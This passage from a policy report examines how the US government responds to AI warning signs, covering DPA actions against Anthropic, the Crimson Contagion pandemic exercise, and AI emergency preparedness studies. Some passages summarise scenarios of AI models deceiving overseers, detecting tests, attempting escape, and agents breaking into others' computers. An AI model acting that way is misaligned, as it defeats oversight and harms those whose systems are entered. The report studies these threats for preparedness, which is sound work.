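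Weak capacity explains the mistakes in the June controls better than it explains delay, since a department with little capacity could still send a questionnaire. The government relied on another company's claim about what Anthropic's model could do, and its letter cut off far more people than it needed to. Within 18 days, officials had to amend and then withdraw the letter. Capacity may also limit the August framework, since Nolan reports that an assortment of officials will run the reviews instead of one agency.

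Ideology as an explanation passes one of the tests set out earlier and fails another. It predicts that policy will change with the president, and policy did change within hours. But a leader who objects to compelling companies should do so consistently, and this administration threatened Anthropic with the DPA, excluded it from military contracts and put its products under export licences, all within four months. Sacks' more specific belief, that licensing would favour the biggest firms, fits the June order well but does not explain why Anthropic had to get a licence in practice.

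This is an unusual case of business power because the companies were divided. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Several leading companies had planned to attend the cancelled signing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order that replaced it. It is hard to argue that their lobbying stopped the original order. Lindblom's version of the theory doesn't require lobbying, and it fits an official's remark that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Culpepper's prediction that business loses once voters notice has not yet come true for the break-ins, which were national news by September, although the state lawsuits fit it better.

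The accord is the best evidence for blame avoidance. The president announced it with great ceremony but issued no order to any company, and his adviser said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In Hood's terms, the government was publicly handing responsibility to the companies. If an agent causes serious damage, officials can say the companies had promised to prevent it. But blame avoidance cannot explain the export letter, because officials who feared blame for a false alarm would not have cut off a popular product based on one report.

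### The case for restraint

The administration's argument about competition is worth taking seriously. If Chinese developers are close behind, a compulsory review that delays every American release could shrink the American lead each time, while its benefit depends on tests that may not reveal much. Thousands of hours of testing did not prevent the dispute over Fable's safeguards. Voluntary cooperation has also led to early government access to new models, staged releases and the private warning about cryptography, and Anthropic restricted Mythos before anyone ordered it to.

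Competition is a weaker reason for refusing to demand information, because handing over test results that a company already holds would not delay a release. The June export controls, by contrast, cut American companies' foreign customers off from two leading American models, which is hard to defend as protecting a lead over China. The administration also never said publicly what would make it change course. The accord mentions future laws without naming an event that would trigger them, and if the unpublished framework names one, the public cannot hold officials to it.

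### Why one company faced compulsion

In both 2026 cases, the government made a request and the company refused, which gave officials a specific firm to act against and a deadline. Officials had no such refusal to respond to after the summer's accidents with AI agents, because the developers disclosed the break-ins, apologised for some of them or promised to do better, and later signed everything the White House asked them to.

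Earlier presidents behaved similarly. Roosevelt sent soldiers to Air Associates after the company's president had defied federal agencies for months, and Trump signed his order on General Motors in 2020 when talks over price and numbers had stalled. In the decision model, C, the cost of acting, is much lower when officials confront a single company they already dislike than when they impose a rule on all its competitors too. An official who asked for a pause and did nothing when the company refused would also have no one to share the blame with.

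A less flattering explanation is that the administration was punishing a critic. Lin concluded this about the Pentagon's label, but the Washington court found that the reason was Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. Just Security noted in June that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models. The developer that complied with the government's request that month is a useful comparison, but unlike Anthropic, it was also not suing the government. Because only Anthropic has received either kind of order, these cases cannot show whether the government acted because of the company's refusals or its politics.

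If refusal provokes compulsion, voluntary terms are stronger than they look, because companies have now seen what happens to one that refuses. Gaynor claimed in March 2020 that the DPA provided this kind of leverage, but companies then had little reason to believe him. This leverage works only when officials know what to ask for. In 2026 they asked for a contract term and a pause, and within days companies either complied or fought back. Nobody has publicly reported that officials asked OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to stop running the agents that were breaking into other people's computers.

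## Exercises and forecasts of future responses to AI warning signs

Governments have had few AI warning signs to respond to, and none was a catastrophe. To study how officials might handle a worse one, researchers have to use exercises, in which officials act out an emergency, or written scenarios and forecasts. Both are weak evidence, because the players face no real consequences and the writers choose what happens. But one large American exercise took place only months before a real emergency much like the one it simulated, so we can see how accurate it was.

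### Crimson Contagion

Between January and August 2019, the US health department (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of influenza pandemic exercises. The largest, from 13 to 16 August, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, tourists carry a new virus home from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. When the World Health Organization declares a pandemic 47 days later, officials expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Pulse Uganda.

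HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, which opens its draft report of October 2019 on the exercise, found that the laws putting HHS in charge of a pandemic were insufficient and often conflicted, and that the government had too little money for the response. Participants did not know whether they could use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which covers priority-rated orders and allocation, to relieve shortages of medical supplies. The act's definition of national defence did not explicitly mention health care. Participants were also unsure whether the department's rules for rated orders applied to an emergency outside the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law.

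Participants in the 2019 Crimson Contagion pandemic exercise never worked out "how, or if" they could use the Defense Production Act. The final version of the report, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), adds that nobody discussed Titles III and VII, under which the government could have paid for new factories or let rival suppliers coordinate.

A lawyer could probably have settled the main doubts within weeks, because the act's definition already covered emergency preparedness and HHS had finished its own Title I rule in 2015. The confusion in 2019 therefore looks more like unfamiliarity with the law, a form of weak capacity, than a real legal dispute.

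The shortage of money was harder to fix. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new flu strain appeared. On 1 January 2020, the health secretary's two emergency funds held about $105 million and $56,508, according to a majority staff report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Together, the funds held about 1 per cent of the estimate.

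Many of the problems in the exercise recurred in 2020. HHS expected foreign countries to keep scarce supplies for their own citizens, and China did. In the exercise, a state asked for all the stockpiled ventilators it thought had been allocated to it, and HHS refused because it assessed the state's needs differently. Seven months later, New York's governor and the president were arguing about how many ventilators New York needed.

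The exercise was a poorer guide to the disease itself. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed it, later told House investigators that the government's flu plan had assumed there would be tests, a stockpiled drug and candidate vaccines, but "We had none of any of those" (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Transcribed Interview of Dr Kadlec*, 2022). The plan also had not allowed for so many people spreading the virus without symptoms. Crimson Contagion exposed faults in the government that would have mattered in almost any pandemic, and exposing such general faults is probably the most that an AI exercise can do too.

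### What officials did with the findings

Several officials told the Senate committee that the findings came too late to use. Rick Bright, who then ran the federal agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies, disagreed, saying that drafts had circulated for comment and that "many still chose to ignore it" or failed to act on it. HuffPost, summarising the New York Times, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons.

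Both accounts can be partly true. Nobody could have built a mask industry between October and March, but five months was enough to write a memo on Title I and draft a model contract.

The findings were not new. In 2015 government researchers had estimated that a flu pandemic would require between 1.7 billion and 3.5 billion respirators in their base case. A 2018 exercise for senior officials had also included a warning of a "significant lack" of respirators. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had suggested including a pandemic in its 2018 national exercise, but put hurricanes first. States had rated pandemics among their five greatest threats, yet in 2017 only 3 per cent of the exercises in FEMA's national programme dealt with infectious disease.

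Outsiders had no more success. In November 2019, a Washington research centre published a report on how badly prepared the country was. J. Stephen Morrison, who ran the centre's global health programme, said White House officials met the report's recommendations with silence and even resistance, according to Frontline's *I Feel Anguished*.

### Studies of readiness for AI emergencies

Nobody can yet check an AI scenario in this way. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign state stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the government could detect and respond to the threat, and looked for gaps.

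In the loss-of-control story, a new model speeds up one company's research tenfold. Tests suggest that it is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and it can tell when they are testing it. The company uses it anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. Worried employees might have warned the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

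Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including regular government interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline answered by trained people, inspectors based inside the companies, emergency drills and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. They wrote while the Biden administration's reporting order was in force, so their description of the government is now out of date. They also reasoned about what officials could do but did not test any officials.

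Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, borrowed a method from defence planning. They argue that governments should ask which abilities would help in many different AI crises, rather than try to guess which crisis is most likely. They listed 65 abilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. They considered four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they varied three features of each class, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

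The researchers then judged whether each ability applied to a scenario, whether a government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they treat the results as illustrative.

In most cases they thought a government could not use the ability in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could cope with parts of a biological or cyber emergency, but much less with a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 only about 28 per cent of the time:

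0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

In reality the chances are not independent, since a government that neglects one ability probably neglects others. The figure of 12 also depends on the judgment of the researchers who chose the scenarios and the list. Still, their finding about preparation fits Crimson Contagion, where a few unanswered questions left a law unused.

### Will warning signs move governments?

*The Defense Production Act and the Failure to Prepare for Catastrophic Incidents* (Brown 2020) concludes that the 2009 H1N1 flu was not the warning the United States needed. Jared Brown, a former federal official, had hoped it would be, and once believed that a bad enough event would change the politics. In April 2009, early figures from Mexico suggested that the new strain might kill between 1 and 10 per cent of the people it infected. The government reacted at once and asked Brown, then a junior analyst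 at the Department of Transportation, to help work out how it could use the Defense Production Act (DPA). H1N1 turned out to be far milder.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become involved more gradually. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments intervene. They doubt that light regulation can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their militaries and economies. They therefore want countries to start building the legal and technical means to halt AI development, even if there is not yet the political will to use them.

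Some researchers doubt that warning signs will be clear enough to force a decision. Wasil and colleagues warn that scientists may not agree about the dangers until an emergency is very close. In their scenario, a model sometimes tries to deceive its overseers or break out, but the attempts seem to have no motive and it otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant, so a company could honestly call the behavior a bug. Mengesha and colleagues write that disagreement over where a danger threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

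The early weeks of COVID-19 were ambiguous too. Kadlec's staff planned for two diseases, one like SARS and one like influenza, because they did not know which they faced. Chinese health officials had reported that 1 per cent of infected people had no symptoms, but on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* the share was nearly half.

Officials can also suffer for bringing bad news. Kadlec's department flew home 321 Americans from the ship, about 14 of whom were known to be infected, which doubled the American case count. He says HHS's chief of staff told him that Trump wanted him fired for it. The account is second-hand, and Kadlec kept his job, but others in the department could have concluded that bringing bad news was risky.

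Events in 2026 favour the doubters so far. The summer's break-ins by AI agents were public, repeated and embarrassing to the government, but led only to a voluntary accord. Nobody is known to have died in them, though, so the hopeful view has not been properly tested. In the meantime, H1N1 suggests that when a frightening signal turns out to be mild, people may prepare less for the next one.

### Checking earlier expectations

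The table compares what some people expected before mid-2026 with what happened. Wasil and colleagues did not claim that their scenario would come true, but its assumptions about politics can still be checked.

| Source | Expectation | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2023, as reported by Wasil and colleagues | AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026 | No such attack is publicly known |
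| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Congress takes no major action, and officials worry more about China and misuse than about loss of control | Largely right |
| The same scenario | Big technology companies oppose regulation | Partly right, but Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Governments become more involved as AI gains strategic weight | Right, though the firmest orders concerned a military contract and foreign access |

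These results are less impressive than they look. Congress had passed no major AI law in 2024, so the scenario only required assuming that this would continue. Barnett and Scher gave no date, so their prediction is hard to refute. Amodei described what AI could make possible, so the absence of an attack does not prove him wrong. But people who doubt the danger can point to such dates once they pass, and officials who doubt it will expect more blame for a false alarm.

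The expectations were also wrong about what the government would demand. Someone who forecast in 2025 that the government would soon threaten an AI company with the DPA would have been right, but might have expected it to object to too few safeguards, when it actually objected to too many.

### Where the historical comparisons break down

The earlier cases are a fair guide to the relationship between officials and AI firms. Like the car makers of 1941, AI companies know more about their products than the government does, and officials tried voluntary terms first with both.

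The comparison with war is weakest on what the government needs from industry. In 1941 the United States needed more aircraft, and competition with Germany was a reason to order firms to make them. With AI, the most important order may be to stop or slow down, and competition with China is an argument against giving it. No event like Pearl Harbor has settled who or what the enemy is, either. Some officials fear Chinese hackers, others fear the models themselves, and a few seem more worried about regulators than about either threat.

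Speed is another difference. Machine tools for a new aircraft plant took up to a year to arrive, so a month's delay added only modestly to the total time. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, AI research runs at ten times its earlier pace. At that pace, a company would make about four years' worth of ordinary progress in the five months between the statement on extinction risk and Biden's order. That is only a scenario, but even a much smaller speed-up would make it riskier for governments to take their usual time to consult.

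Some AI firms have asked for regulation, whereas the car makers resisted production cuts in 1941 and the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied against using the DPA in 2020. This should make it politically easier for governments to act. But a company that favours a general law may still fight an order aimed at itself, and its rivals may suspect that it wants rules they cannot afford to follow.

Banks are a useful comparison for measurement because they tidied their accounts before federal examinations. If an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test, the company itself may not know what is being hidden from the examiner. Bank supervisors never had to deal with that problem, and they still took years to act on faults they could see.

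### Triggers and named agencies

Deciding in advance how to respond to a warning can shorten delay. Several AI developers have published "if-then commitments", which name a dangerous ability and the precautions they will take if a model reaches it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these thresholds differ a good deal between companies, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Prompt corrective action in banking had a similar weakness, because it relied on capital figures that fell too late.

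A government could avoid part of this problem by tying the trigger to an event that outsiders can confirm, such as an AI agent entering another organisation's computers without permission. The automatic response could be mild, perhaps a demand for the company's records within a week. But companies disclosed most of the 2026 break-ins themselves, and some might keep quiet if each disclosure brought a legal demand. The trigger would therefore work better alongside a duty to report.

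Naming a responsible agency takes little effort, but the role easily becomes a formality. Under a 2016 presidential directive, HHS could lead the response to a pandemic, but it could not assign tasks to other departments. During Crimson Contagion, HHS and FEMA both sent briefings to the White House that contained some different information, and senior officials did not know which to use. In December 2017, departments had agreed to review the two directives on who leads in an emergency. Five years later, the Senate committee's staff found that neither had been revised. An agency in charge of AI emergencies would need its own money and the authority to assign work to other departments.

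The resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues propose would get information to the government sooner. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had access, however, so having inspectors would not by itself make officials act on the findings.

### Rehearsal and duties to explain

The best evidence for rehearsal comes from the *Diamond Princess*. Kadlec says that his department had spent a year and a half working with Japan on how to bring infected Americans home, in preparation for the Tokyo Olympics. They planned to test this in March 2020 by flying 40 actors from Osaka to Hawaii, but the ship arrived before the test and they moved 321 real passengers instead. Kadlec was describing his own success, but the contrast with masks is striking. Officials had planned the specific task of evacuation with the people who would carry it out, while Crimson Contagion had ended with a list of recommendations.

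For AI, the equivalent would be to prepare in advance a questionnaire under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a list of the people at each company who must answer it, and a legal opinion on what the government can demand. Officials could test the questionnaire on a willing company. This would cost very little compared with the billions that a pandemic requires, but the questionnaire would be useless whenever Congress let the act lapse.

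Congress has already tried to make agencies prepare by setting deadlines and requiring paperwork, and Brown describes poor results. In 2009 it ordered six agencies to write rules for using Title I by July 2010. The Transportation Department finished in October 2012 and HHS in 2015, while the Defense Department had still not written its rule for water resources in April 2020. The five finished rules mostly copied one from 1984. No companies replied when Transportation and HHS asked for public comments.

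In 2014 Congress tried again. It told the interagency Defense Production Act Committee to plan for using Title I of the act, and it required senior officials to sign a statement that they agreed with the committee's annual report, hoping this would make them read it. In a 2019 report, HHS told Congress that its rule was still a draft, four years after HHS had finished writing it. The committee's *Calendar Year 2019 Report to Congress* (2020) is dated 17 September 2020, six months after Trump invoked the act.

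An annual duty to report therefore seems to do little. A duty triggered by a specific event may do more, because a named official has to answer while people still care. The 1991 banking law works this way when regulators leave a failing bank open. Congress could similarly require an official to tell it, within two weeks of a serious AI incident, whether the government had demanded the company's records and, if not, why. Nobody has tested such a rule for AI, and officials might learn to give the same stock explanation every time.

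The decision model gives a rough idea of what these remedies could achieve. Let N be the cost to an official of having to explain why they waited. Adding N to the model lowers the threshold to

p* = (C + F − N) / (q·L + F)

The table starts from the earlier invented numbers (L = 100, q = 0.5, C = 10, F = 20) and compares a crisis in which the odds of real danger double every week with one in which they double every three months.

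| Remedy | Threshold | Weekly doubling | Three-monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | – | – |
| A fixed trigger halves the blame for a false alarm (F = 10) | 0.33 | 4 days earlier | 8 weeks earlier |
| Rehearsal makes the order work better (q = 0.6) | 0.38 | 2 days earlier | 4 weeks earlier |
| A duty to explain makes waiting costly (N = 5) | 0.36 | 3 days earlier | 6 weeks earlier |
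| All three | 0.21 | 10 days earlier | 19 weeks earlier |

The remedies save far more time when warnings build up slowly, as the doubters expect AI warnings to do. They help less when an official strongly objects to acting. If C is 60, even all three remedies together lower the threshold only to 93 per cent.
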